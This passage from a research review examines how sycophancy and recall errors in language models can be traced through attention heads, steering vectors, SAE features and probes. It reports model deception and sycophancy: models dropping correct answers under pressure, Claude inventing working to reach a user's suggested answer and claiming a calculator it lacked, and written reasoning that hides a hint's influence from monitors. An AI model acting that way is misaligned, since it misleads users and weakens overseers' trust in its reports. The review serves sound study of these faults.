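The same study tried to isolate the effect of a hint as a single direction. For each question, the researchers subtracted the model's internal state without a hint from its state with one, then added the difference to the run without a hint. This flipped 63% to 82% of the answers. Adding the average difference across all questions flipped no more than 7%, about the same as adding a random direction. The researchers conclude that the signal is entangled with the content of each question. A simpler explanation is that different hints name different letters, so averaging "choose A", "choose B" and "choose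 C" cancels out most of the effect.

### Two routes to the same heads

Persuasive arguments seem to reach the retrieval heads in another way. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) put a logical, emotional or credibility-based argument for a wrong answer before the answer options. In Llama-3, one head in layer 17, which copies whichever option it attends to, had by far the largest effect. Most of that effect came from where the head attended. Restoring only its attention pattern from a run without the argument raised the probability of the right answer by 42.1 percentage points on average, compared with 47.3 for restoring its whole output.

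Where it attends depends mainly on one number at each option:

attention score of an option ≈ strength of the query × fixed match × option's routing value

The first two factors are the same for every option, so the option with the highest routing value gets the most attention. Suppose the two factors multiply to 2, and the right and wrong options have routing values of 3 and 1, so their scores are 6 and 2. If the argument changes the routing values to 1.5 and 2.5, the scores become 3 and 5, and the head copies the wrong option. Sun and colleagues found that directly changing the routing value steered the choice. They traced the change back to earlier heads that attend to keywords in the argument.

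Unlike the opinion heads, which write to the last token, these earlier heads write to the options' positions. The order of the prompt probably explains this difference. Attention carries information only forward through the text, so an argument placed before the options can change the states at those options, but an objection made after them can only affect later positions. If that is right, an engineer who fixes one route could leave the other open, even though both end at the same kind of retrieval head.

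### Does it matter who holds the opinion?

The order might also help explain a disagreement about authority. Wang and colleagues had users describe themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, which changed the sycophancy rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any of seven models. First-person opinions ("I believe") swayed the models more than opinions attributed to somebody else, by 13.6 points on average.

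Joswin and colleagues gave three models hints that attributed the same wrong answer to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. All three models followed the hint more often when its source was more senior. With the physician's hint, accuracy fell from about 60% without a hint to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma. The exact size of the drop is unclear, because they describe these figures as covering only questions that the models got right without a hint, which doesn't fit a baseline of 60%.

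The hint's position in the prompt might explain the difference, but grammatical person can't, because the physician's hint was in the third person, which should have weakened it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's claim from the start of the prompt to the end raised sycophancy in all five models tested, by 2.6 to 9.9 points. This shows only that a late claim has more influence, not that the model attends more to a late speaker's credentials. The studies also differ in subject matter and in how they describe expertise, so settling the question would take an experiment that varies position and expertise together.

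Wang and colleagues say a user's expertise has no effect because the models don't represent it. Their evidence is that the hidden states for beginners, intermediates and experts overlap at Llama's last layer. But the states at that layer mostly reflect the next word, and the three groups got similar answers, so we would expect their states to be similar. The model could have represented the user's expertise in earlier layers without using it.

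### Heads that hold the model back

Ablating attention heads can also make sycophancy much worse. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and looked for heads involved in both sycophancy and judging false statements. For sycophancy, the score was

importance of a head = size of (its average output for wrong opinions − its average output for correct opinions)

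The second ranking compared true and false statements in the same way. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 appeared in both rankings, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%. Setting the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts went from 69% to 70%.

This result can be reconciled with the opinion-head result because the two studies compare different things. Chen, Ying and colleagues compare prompts with and without an opinion, while Pandey compares wrong opinions with correct ones. A head that records only that the user named B would respond much the same whether B was right or wrong, so it would largely cancel out of Pandey's comparison, while a head that detects errors would stand out. Removing the first kind of head should make a model less sycophantic,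 and removing the second should make it more so, as the two studies found. Both studies include Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, so checking whether the two sets of heads overlap would be fairly easy.

Pandey concludes that sycophantic models notice the error and agree anyway. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the models carry a signal that the user is wrong and this signal makes them less likely to agree. The comparison averages over wrong opinions, apparently including ones the model didn't agree with. Showing that a model noticed an error and agreed anyway would require finding the signal in the cases where it agreed. Also, if a model can judge facts just as well without these heads, they can't be the only place where it detects errors. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy stayed at 50% without them, which is no better than guessing between true and false.

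In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found much less overlap between truthfulness and sycophancy. They studied Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B under bare objections, comparing replies in which the model gave way with replies in which it stood firm. Only about a third of the top 32 heads for this contrast were also top heads for truthfulness, and the two sets of directions pointed slightly away from each other. Steering Gemma-3 towards truthfulness improved its answers but did little to stop it from abandoning correct ones.

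The choice of contrast again affects the results. Pandey's sycophancy ranking scores heads by their response to false claims, so we would expect it to overlap with heads that judge false statements. Comparing cases where the model gives in to a challenge with cases where it keeps its answer holds the challenge constant. However, these examples include the model's second reply, so a probe on Gemma's residual stream that was 99.6% accurate may have been partly recognising phrases such as "My apologies".

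### Repairs compared with prompting

Genadi and colleagues compared steering the located attention heads with telling the model not to agree with incorrect statements. For the steering, they trained a probe on each head, selected the heads whose probes were most accurate, and pushed those heads' outputs away from the sycophantic direction. The table gives the share of correct answers that each model abandoned when challenged, and its overall accuracy after the challenge.

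| Method | Gemma-3: correct answers abandoned | Gemma-3: accuracy after challenge | Llama-3.2: correct answers abandoned | Llama-3.2: accuracy after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40.7% | 42.6% | 51.7% | 37.2% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 40.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| Random direction in the heads | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Probe direction in the heads | 34.4% | 53.6% | 25.0% | 49.3% |

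Steering the heads reduced abandonment more than the instruction did in both models. It also worked better than steering the MLP layers or the residual stream, where the probes had been highly accurate. The component where probes detect a behaviour most accurately is therefore not necessarily the best one to steer.

Steering's advantage over prompting is less clear than it appears in the table. In Llama, accuracy after the challenge was almost the same with steering as with prompting, because the prompt also improved the model's first answers, from 51.8% to 58.5%. In Gemma, steering raised accuracy after the challenge by 11 points, but only about 5 of those points came from correct answers that the model kept, and the rest came from wrong first answers that it corrected. The percentages fit a test set of about 164 questions, which would mean that Gemma abandoned 31 of 90 correct answers with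 steering and 35 of 86 without it.

Results were mixed on two other sets of questions. Steering cut Gemma's abandonment rate from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of science questions. For Llama on MMLU, the abandonment rate was slightly lower with the instruction (58.3%) than with steering (58.8%). An engineer would reasonably try the instruction first, since it requires no access to the model's internals.

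### Training only the located heads

Engineers can also use the located heads to decide what to retrain. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method as pinpoint tuning. Before tuning, when a user challenged its answer without giving a reason, Llama-2-13B Chat wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.92% of questions and changed its answer from right to wrong on 81.11%.

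To find the heads, they ran prompts in which the user doubted the answer and replaced each head's output with its output from a prompt in which the user agreed. They measured how much each replacement directly changed the model's preference for "Apologies" over "Yes". About 4% of heads had a noticeable effect, and ablating more and more of them cut the share of replies with an apology from 100% to 18%. They then fine-tuned only the heads with the strongest effects. They report that this reduced sycophancy at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning and did much less damage to arithmetic and programming.

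This result is more practical than a map of attention heads, though some of the benefit may come from changing so few parameters, regardless of which ones. The search also targeted apologies, which are not quite the same as wrong answers. In one example from Genadi and colleagues, a steered model says "My apologies" and then correctly answers whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans.

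Sun and colleagues made a still smaller change. They left the model's original weights alone and trained a correction to the keys of the retrieval heads, which determine where those heads attend:

new key = old key + B(Aᵀh)

Here h is the state at a token, Aᵀ extracts two features from it, and B converts them into an adjustment. On new questions, this correction raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points across four models, and the models kept about 95% to 96% of their answers without persuasive text. Applying the same kind of correction to random heads in the same layers had a negligible effect, which supports the choice of heads more directly than a comparison with full fine-tuning can.

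The correction was less selective in a second task, where models chose the best of four web documents and one contained an instruction to favour it. They chose that document 29 to 47 points less often after the correction, but they also changed 18% to 32% of their choices when no document contained such an instruction. Both tasks were multiple choice, and the training needed examples with a known wrong target, which an engineer won't always have for ordinary conversations.

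Training can greatly reduce sycophancy without first locating the heads responsible. Pandey used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to fine-tune two models on 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Meta's update from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B, which changed only the post-training, cut sycophancy from 39% to 3.5%. These tests used different questions and measures from those for pinpoint tuning, so they don't show which approach is better.

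Pandey warns that such training may only mask the problem, because the heads shared by sycophancy and false statements remained afterwards. In the Llama update, the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. But silencing the shared heads made Gemma-2-2B *more* sycophantic, so a good repair ought to leave them in place. An engineer could better tell whether training had removed the cause or hidden it by checking, before and after training, whether the opinion heads carry the user's wrong answer to the last token.

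## Can attribution explain flattery and reasoning bent toward the user?

In the multiple-choice experiments, a sycophantic answer differed from a correct one by a single letter, so researchers could attribute the difference between two logits. Flattery is seldom confined to one token. Suppose a user writes that everyone at work is against him and that walking out without notice would prove his strength. One reply might call the plan brave, while another acknowledges his frustration but asks how he will pay the rent. Both might open with "It sounds like", and changing one word wouldn't turn the first into the second, so an engineer has to compare the whole replies.

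The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log-probability of a reply = sum, over its tokens, of log(probability of the token given everything before it)

This provides a single number to attribute, but it covers every token, including those unrelated to flattery. If the flattering reply is also longer or more emphatic, some of the attribution will go to features that affect length and emphasis.

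### Comparing whole replies

Dupre la Tour and Mossing took this approach with a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, a behavior they call undesirable validation. They chose prompts that the model answered well on some attempts and badly on others, and collected 148 pairs of replies, one good and one bad for each prompt. They then ranked SAE features by the average difference in attribution score between the bad reply and the good one.

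These scores cover only the prompt's tokens, where a feature's activity is the same whichever reply follows. The difference between the scores therefore comes entirely from the slopes, which measure how strongly the feature promotes each reply. So the method finds features that made bad replies more likely in general. It can't show why the model gave the bad reply on one attempt and the good one on the next, because that depended on random sampling. It also misses anything that develops during the reply, such as an enthusiastic first sentence that makes later criticism less likely.

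They steered with each of the top 100 features separately, turning it down in the faulty model or up in a second model without the fault, and GPT-5 graded the new replies. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, in both directions, and their average effect was larger. Many of the effects also fell outside the typical range for random features.

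The comparison was somewhat lopsided, since two models can differ in many ways unrelated to validation. But attribution needs only the faulty model, which is a practical advantage because an engineer won't always have a well-behaved version to compare it with.

### A lever that has little to do with pleasing anyone

Dupre la Tour and Mossing also applied the method, this time using 35 pairs of replies, to a model that had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had started misbehaving much more broadly. The same feature ranked first in both tests. Turning it up in a well-behaved model increased misaligned replies by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. These figures are presumably percentage points, since the model in the first test showed no misalignment before steering.

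Dupre la Tour and Mossing call this the "provocative" feature. It promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and is most active on heated political writing. Steering with it produced aggressive replies that often used violent language. An engineer looking through feature labels for something like "flattery" or "agreement" would have missed it.

Perhaps undesirable validation is largely a matter of intensity. The feature also promotes "embrace", "utterly" and "EVERYTHING", which would suit a reply urging the user to quit today and never look back. The feature may look hostile only because intense writing on the internet is often hostile.

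The wording of the prompts might also explain it. A feature for heated writing would be active if the simulated users expressed their beliefs heatedly, and the model may have been matching their tone. Engineers could check this by stating the same beliefs more calmly and seeing whether the model validates them less often.

Less encouragingly, the feature may override a model's usual restraint when someone turns it up, but have contributed little to the original fault. The 53% and 40% come from models that didn't have the fault, so they show what the feature can cause. Its high attribution score suggests that it was also active in the faulty model and contributed to the fault, but that score is an estimate. Turning the feature down in the faulty model is the more relevant test. Dupre la Tour and Mossing ran that test on all 100 features, but they single this one out only for its effect when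 turned up.

Choosing features by their labels can still work when the goal is to produce a behaviour. In *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct more sycophantic, starting from the average difference between its internal states for 50 pairs of answers. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge from each feature's label whether it was related to sycophancy, then removed the unrelated features and added related ones that the small sample had missed. This raised the success rate on 50 open-ended questions from 20% to 34%. Their filter would probably have discarded the "provocative" feature as noise. That would do little harm when creating sycophancy, but someone debugging it could lose the best lead.

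### Separating agreement from praise

A collection of replies graded as undesirable validation may mix agreement with a false belief, praise for the person and sympathy that has gone too far. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* examined whether a model represents agreement and praise separately. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated

direction = average state when the behaviour is present − average state when it is absent

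They did this for sycophantic agreement with false claims, genuine agreement with true ones, and praise, mainly in Qwen3-30B-Instruct, using simple arithmetic and factual statements. In layers 2 to 10, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. That similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout.

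The researchers then steered with each direction and measured how much the other behaviours changed. The table gives percentage points, averaged over layers.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
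| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

An engineer who stops a model from accepting false claims could therefore leave its flattery unchanged. But the evidence is indirect. The researchers kept only questions the model could answer, so sycophantic agreement started near 0%, and the steering created it instead of removing it. The praise came from phrases they had inserted into the replies.

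They also tested Qwen3-30B on 2,451 harder prompts about common misconceptions, where 49.8% of its replies agreed with a false claim before any steering. The agreement direction still affected sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as the other behaviours. But these prompts contain no natural flattery, so nobody yet knows whether the praise direction found in inserted compliments is the one a model uses when it flatters someone unprompted. It is also unclear how much the agreement direction reflects only that the model's statement is false, and the paper does not settle how the direction relates to honesty.

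Sycophancy also has softer forms. *PARROT* (2025) reviews work that counts hedging to protect the user's feelings, and accepting the user's framing of a problem, as sycophantic. Neither of the directions above was built to capture these behaviors.

Earlier researchers had successfully steered "sycophancy" as if it were one thing. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* explains that this worked because a direction averaged over mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each component, so it can move several behaviours together. The same may be true of the "provocative" feature, so its effect on both validation and broader misalignment doesn't show that the two have the same cause.

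### Persona vectors and their side effects

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such directions. Their software turns a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, into contrasting replies, filters them and extracts a vector, according to *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026). Researchers can then detect the trait by measuring how far the model's state points along the vector, or reduce it by subtracting the vector from the state.

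Kelkar and colleagues asked whether the vector needs to come from examples of sycophancy. They compared a vector built from about 2,000 labelled examples of sycophantic and honest answers with ready-made vectors for general characters, including a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate. Each character vector was the difference between the model's average state while playing the character and its usual state.

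The test used 300 philosophy questions. Each prompt stated the user's opinion and offered two answers, one of which matched it. The sycophancy score was the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other answer.

On average, the three character vectors lowered this score 68% as much as the purpose-built vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. Yet they were almost unrelated to that vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. As with Kazei's three "refusal" directions, steering in quite different directions had similar effects. The characters' names also did not reliably predict what their vectors would do. Adding vectors for a scientist and a contrarian reduced agreement in Gemma, but in Qwen only subtracting them did.

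Random vectors, which serve as a control, lowered the score by only 0.15 on average in Gemma, and each of the three characters did clearly better. In Qwen they lowered it by 0.76, roughly a third to a half of the characters' effect, so part of the improvement in Qwen may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

A model can also appear less sycophantic because its answers depend less on the question. The skeptic vector lowered Gemma's rate of agreement with the user by 9.6 percentage points, from about 60% to about 50%. Each question appeared with its answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would agree exactly 50% of the time. Gemma already picked the first answer 93% of the time before steering. The lower rate alone can't show whether Gemma deferred less to the user or its answers stopped depending on the question, so the sycophancy score is more informative.

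Kelkar and colleagues checked steering for side effects by giving Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. With the skeptic or judge vector, the model gave the right fact every time, as it did without steering. With the devil's advocate vector, the AI grader couldn't resolve three cases. Strong steering with a pacifist vector made the model repeat "the truth that is the truth". Sixteen claims are too few to rule out harm to accuracy, and the researchers did not test the model's general abilities.

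Steering can also change a model's tone without changing its choice of answer. In one example, Gemma's unsteered reply flattered a user writing as John Locke, while its reply with the skeptic vector respectfully disagreed with him. Gemma's multiple-choice answer to the same question did not change.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

Sycophancy can also affect the steps a model writes before its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to solve a problem that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote out a solution and gave the cosine a value beginning 0.8, which leads to the user's answer because 5 × 0.8 = 4. The true value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so the model's working doesn't look absurd.

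The researchers built an attribution graph for the digit 8, which can be read backwards from the output:

1. Features for saying "8" received input from features representing 4 / 5 = 0.8.
2. Those features received input from "4" and "divide by 5" features.
3. The "4" came from the user's suggested answer.
4. The "5" came from the problem and from the model's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5".

According to the graph, the model divided the user's answer by 5 to find the intermediate value it needed, then presented that value as the result of a calculation. Suppressing the "4", "5" or "divide by 5" features moved the model away from answering 0.8. Suppressing the later features made an 8 less likely, and suppressing any group weakened the groups after it, as expected from the graph.

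Lindsey and colleagues then changed the user's suggested answer, and each time the model wrote steps that led to the new suggestion. When they did the same with √0.64, which the model can calculate, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the right answer, with some second-guessing. The graph for that problem showed that the model actually calculated the square root.

Changing the user's suggested answer shows that the model's final answer depended on it, and this test requires no access to the network. The attribution graph also shows how the model reached that answer, using a division that appears nowhere in the written solution. The model could have followed the user more simply, for example by inventing an arbitrary cosine and writing "4" at the end. The two methods would call for different checks, because only the arbitrary cosine would leave an arithmetic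 mistake for a reader to find.

In another version, the user suggested no answer, and the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the model was apparently guessing, although the method may have missed something. The model can therefore invent its working even when it has no suggested answer to justify. Lindsey and colleagues describe the example as somewhat artificial, and they had a clear idea of what they would find.

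### Do the written reasons admit the influence?

The model's written solution to the cosine problem shows a calculation but doesn't mention that the model started from the user's answer. If models usually disclosed such influences, engineers could read the explanation instead of using an attribution graph. To measure disclosure, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, select the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and count how often its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

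Estimates of how often a single model acknowledges hints vary widely. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so in 39% of cases, compared with 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put DeepSeek-R1 at 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found 74.8% and attributes the difference from the 39% figure to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

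Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions with several kinds of hint, and used two methods to judge the written reasoning. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgment. Three other AI judges decided the remaining cases.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and AI judges |
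|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in a metadata tag | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is the hint closest to sycophancy, although it tests deference to an expert more than a wish to please the user. The methods also disagree most on this hint. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning didn't rely on the opinion. A model can write that a professor favours B, work through the question as if to check, and arrive at B. Someone monitoring the text would see the hint but could easily conclude that it didn't affect the answer.

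Many users see only the final answer. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it found the hint in 93% of the reasoning and none of the final answers. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment, but the prompt asked them to select exactly one option, so short answers with no explanation would produce the same gap.

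Reasoning length is not a reliable warning sign either. Chen, Benton and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, but Young found no consistent relationship across the 12 models. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the correlation between length and sycophantic answers was weak, and it was positive in some models and settings and negative in others.

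### Does the model decide before it reasons?

If a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer, a probe might still find that influence inside the network. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and kept only replies that didn't mention the hint the model had been given. Their probes had to tell whether the model had switched to the hinted answer or would have chosen it anyway. Probes applied after the reasoning did this better than GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the whole text. Probes applied before the model wrote anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the whole text.

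The probes may have been detecting whether the hinted option was correct, rather than rationalisation. Mirtaheri and Belkin hinted at every option in turn, so the hint was usually right when it matched the answer the model would have given anyway, and more often wrong when the model had to switch to follow it. A probe that could tell true options from false ones would therefore do well even if it detected nothing about the hint's influence. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that models may process correct and misleading hints differently, and they did not test whether the features behind the probes affect the answer.

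They also trained probes to predict which option the hint had named. For expert hints in Qwen3-8B, accuracy at layer 20 was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the 25% expected from guessing in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it settles on an answer. A monitor that sampled only the middle would miss this.

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, reached a different conclusion, that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning. Duszenko tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on science questions, after several turns in which the user had shared doubts or personal stories. To find the sentences that mattered, Duszenko cut the reasoning off before and after each sentence and had the model finish it 20 times from each point:

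importance = share of correct answers when continuing from before the sentence − share when continuing from after it

If 16 of the 20 continuations are correct before a sentence and 4 are correct after it, its importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Duszenko calls a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5. In one example, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and the user suggested tidal waves as the answer to a question about tectonic plates. The model reasoned correctly for four sentences, then cited the tsunami and leaned towards the user's answer.

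That sentence openly gives the reason, but many don't. In a version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama-3.1-8B, an AI classifier labeled 41% of the anchors as plausible but false reasoning and another 7% as misapplied scientific ideas, so nearly half would look to a reader like ordinary mistakes about science. Only 28% involved deferring to the user's suggestion or putting the user's validation ahead of accuracy.

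Despite the name, an "anchor" sentence doesn't seem to fix the outcome. Duszenko found 1,462 sycophantic anchors in that model, and the reported shares imply that they came from about 140 pieces of reasoning, or roughly ten each. The share of correct answers can't fall by 50 points ten times without recovering in between, so the model was apparently wavering.

Duszenko's evidence for a gradual build-up is that probe accuracy rose from 55–68% at the end of the prompt, where guessing gives 50%, to 73–78% at the anchor. This conflicts only partly with the early detection that Mirtaheri and Belkin report, because the models in the two studies chose tokens differently. Mirtaheri and Belkin's models always chose the most likely next token, so the prompt fully determined the answer, even if a probe couldn't read it yet. Duszenko's models chose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt could lead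 to different answers, and no probe could have predicted all of them at the start.

Probing the network was also not always more accurate than reading the text. In the Llama-based model, Duszenko's probe identified anchors with 92% accuracy, compared with 77% for a simple classifier that used only the words. In Falcon-H1R-7B, which has a different architecture, the word classifier reached 76% and the probe 67%.

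When an engineer suspects a specific influence, such as a user's suggested answer, deleting it and rerunning the question several times is simpler than any of these methods. Mirtaheri and Belkin used a run without the hint to label their examples. A probe is worth using when a system has to flag a doubtful answer without a second run. A feature ranking or graph is more useful when nobody knows what to delete, as with a model that flatters users whatever they say.

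## Can attribution show that a model answered a familiar question instead?

Altered riddles are easier to study with attribution methods than flattery is, because each has an original that can serve as the second prompt for patching. Researchers have often shown that models answer the original riddle by mistake, but they have barely begun to study the models' internals to find out why.

### How often models give the old answer

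Fascendini and colleagues gave each of their 60 riddles to nine models ten times, with extended reasoning switched off. The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model answered as if there were a trick when there wasn't. A group of 100 adults showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the genuine riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The comparison is uneven, because the researchers dropped answers from people who already knew a riddle, while many of the riddles were clearly in the models' training data.

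To measure memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the better it did on that riddle and the worse it did on the altered version. A one-standard-deviation increase in similarity to the original text multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 for the original riddle and by 0.76 for the altered one. That increase would lower an even chance of solving an altered riddle to 43% (0.76/1.76).

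A model can know the old answer to a riddle and still answer an altered version correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the original riddles almost word for word, yet they scored 34.6% and 86.0% on the altered versions. Debugging would require finding what causes this difference, but both models are closed, so outside researchers can't inspect their internals.

The 50.7% may also include some recalled answers, because the marking accepts an old answer that still fits. For example, the cowboy's horse could be named after a day of the week even if he leaves on Monday.

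The same failure appears outside riddles. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles. Eleven models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, found that changing one phrase in a primary-school problem could reduce the performance of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 by 60%. Both models reason at length before answering, so extra reasoning doesn't reliably prevent the error. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered competition mathematics problems as well as puzzles, and found that reasoning models often overrode conditions the user had stated explicitly.

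More recent models still make this kind of mistake. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. It resembles an ordinary question about a short trip, but the car has to get there too. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces replies from Gemini and DeepSeek that recommend walking, one of them even after calling the question "trickier than it sounds".

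Li, Zhang and colleagues then wrote 100 new scenarios with hidden conditions and tested ten models on them, using the versions available in July 2026. The models chose the right action 73% of the time when an object had to be at the destination, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of condition. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

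### Three possible causes

One of the riddles that Fascendini and colleagues used is "Feed me I live, give me water I die. What am I?" The answer is fire. The altered version replaces "die" with "thrive", which changes the answer to a plant or any other living thing. If a model answers "fire" to both, at least three different faults could explain the mistake.

The model may ignore the changed word, in which case it would give the same answer with any other word in that place. Or the changed word may make "fire" less likely, but the rest of the familiar wording outweighs it and still leads the model to recall the old answer. Or the riddle format, with its first-person phrasing and closing "What am I?", may push the model towards a clever answer, whether or not it has memorised one.

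Existing behavioural results only partly separate these causes. The high share of errors that involved a nonexistent trick fits all three, because a recalled riddle answer nearly always involves a trick. The memorisation effect is more informative, because format alone wouldn't explain why a model does worse on altered versions of the riddles it knows best.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) also suggests that models recall familiar answers. It tested models on easy questions that closely resemble famous puzzles, and even reasoning models gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. All the models did better when the same problems appeared in a different context. If the new versions still read like puzzles, this improvement is evidence against the puzzle format being the main cause of the errors.

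Jang and colleagues sort the errors of reasoning models into "interpretation overload", "input distrust" and "partial instruction attention". "Partial instruction attention" seems to describe a model that failed to register a word, while "input distrust" seems to describe one that registered the word and then rejected it. But these labels describe behaviour, so they can't show what happened inside the network.

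### A worked riddle

To tell the causes apart, an engineer could run both versions of the riddle and force each reply to begin with "Answer:", so that the next word is the answer itself. The quantity to explain is

gap = logit of "fire" − logit of "plant"

The gaps in the table are invented, and the example assumes that "die" and "thrive" are each a single token, so all the other words line up.

| Cause | Input attribution for "thrive" | Gap with "die" | Gap with "thrive" | Gap with "thrive" after copying in the state of "die" |
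|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | About zero | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Outweighed | Clearly against "fire" | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Format | Could be either | 6 | 2 or 6 | 6 |

The model answers "fire" in every row, so we can't identify the cause from the answer alone. If the model doesn't register the word, changing it has no effect on the gap. If the model registers the word but other factors outweigh it, using "thrive" removes 4 of the 6 units that favour "fire", and copying in the state from "die" restores them.

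However, the changed word is the only difference between the prompts, so copying its state before the first layer is the same as retyping the word. The engineer could get that result without patching, by comparing the two gaps. Patching becomes useful in later layers. Suppose copying the state at layer 5 still raises the gap from 2 to 6, but copying it at layer 15 leaves it at 2. Attention heads between those layers must have carried the difference to other positions. The engineer could look for those heads and for the point where the recalled answer overtakes the new information.

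Finding no effect from patching at one layer doesn't prove that the model failed to register the word. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the copied state may not suit its new context, or that several circuits may do the same job. It recommends combining patching with ablation, trying new prompts, and copying unrelated states as a control.

Patching the changed word also can't distinguish format from the other two causes, because both versions of the riddle have the same format. Input attribution has a similar problem, because "What am I?" may support "fire" and "plant" about equally, and most of its influence would then cancel out of the gap between them. A better test would use newly written questions with the same format and no famous original, such as "Wash me I shine, leave me in the rain I rust. What am I?" If the model gives a sensible literal answer to most of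 these, format is probably not the main cause. If it still gives far-fetched answers, recall can't be the whole explanation.

### Evidence that the condition counts but loses

The closest thing to this experiment on a real failure is the car-wash test. Li, Zhang and colleagues forced seven open models to begin their replies with "Final:" and measured how strongly each preferred "walk" to "drive":

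score = log-probability of "walk" − log-probability of "drive"

When the car wash was 100 metres away, six of the seven models preferred walking under all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8.

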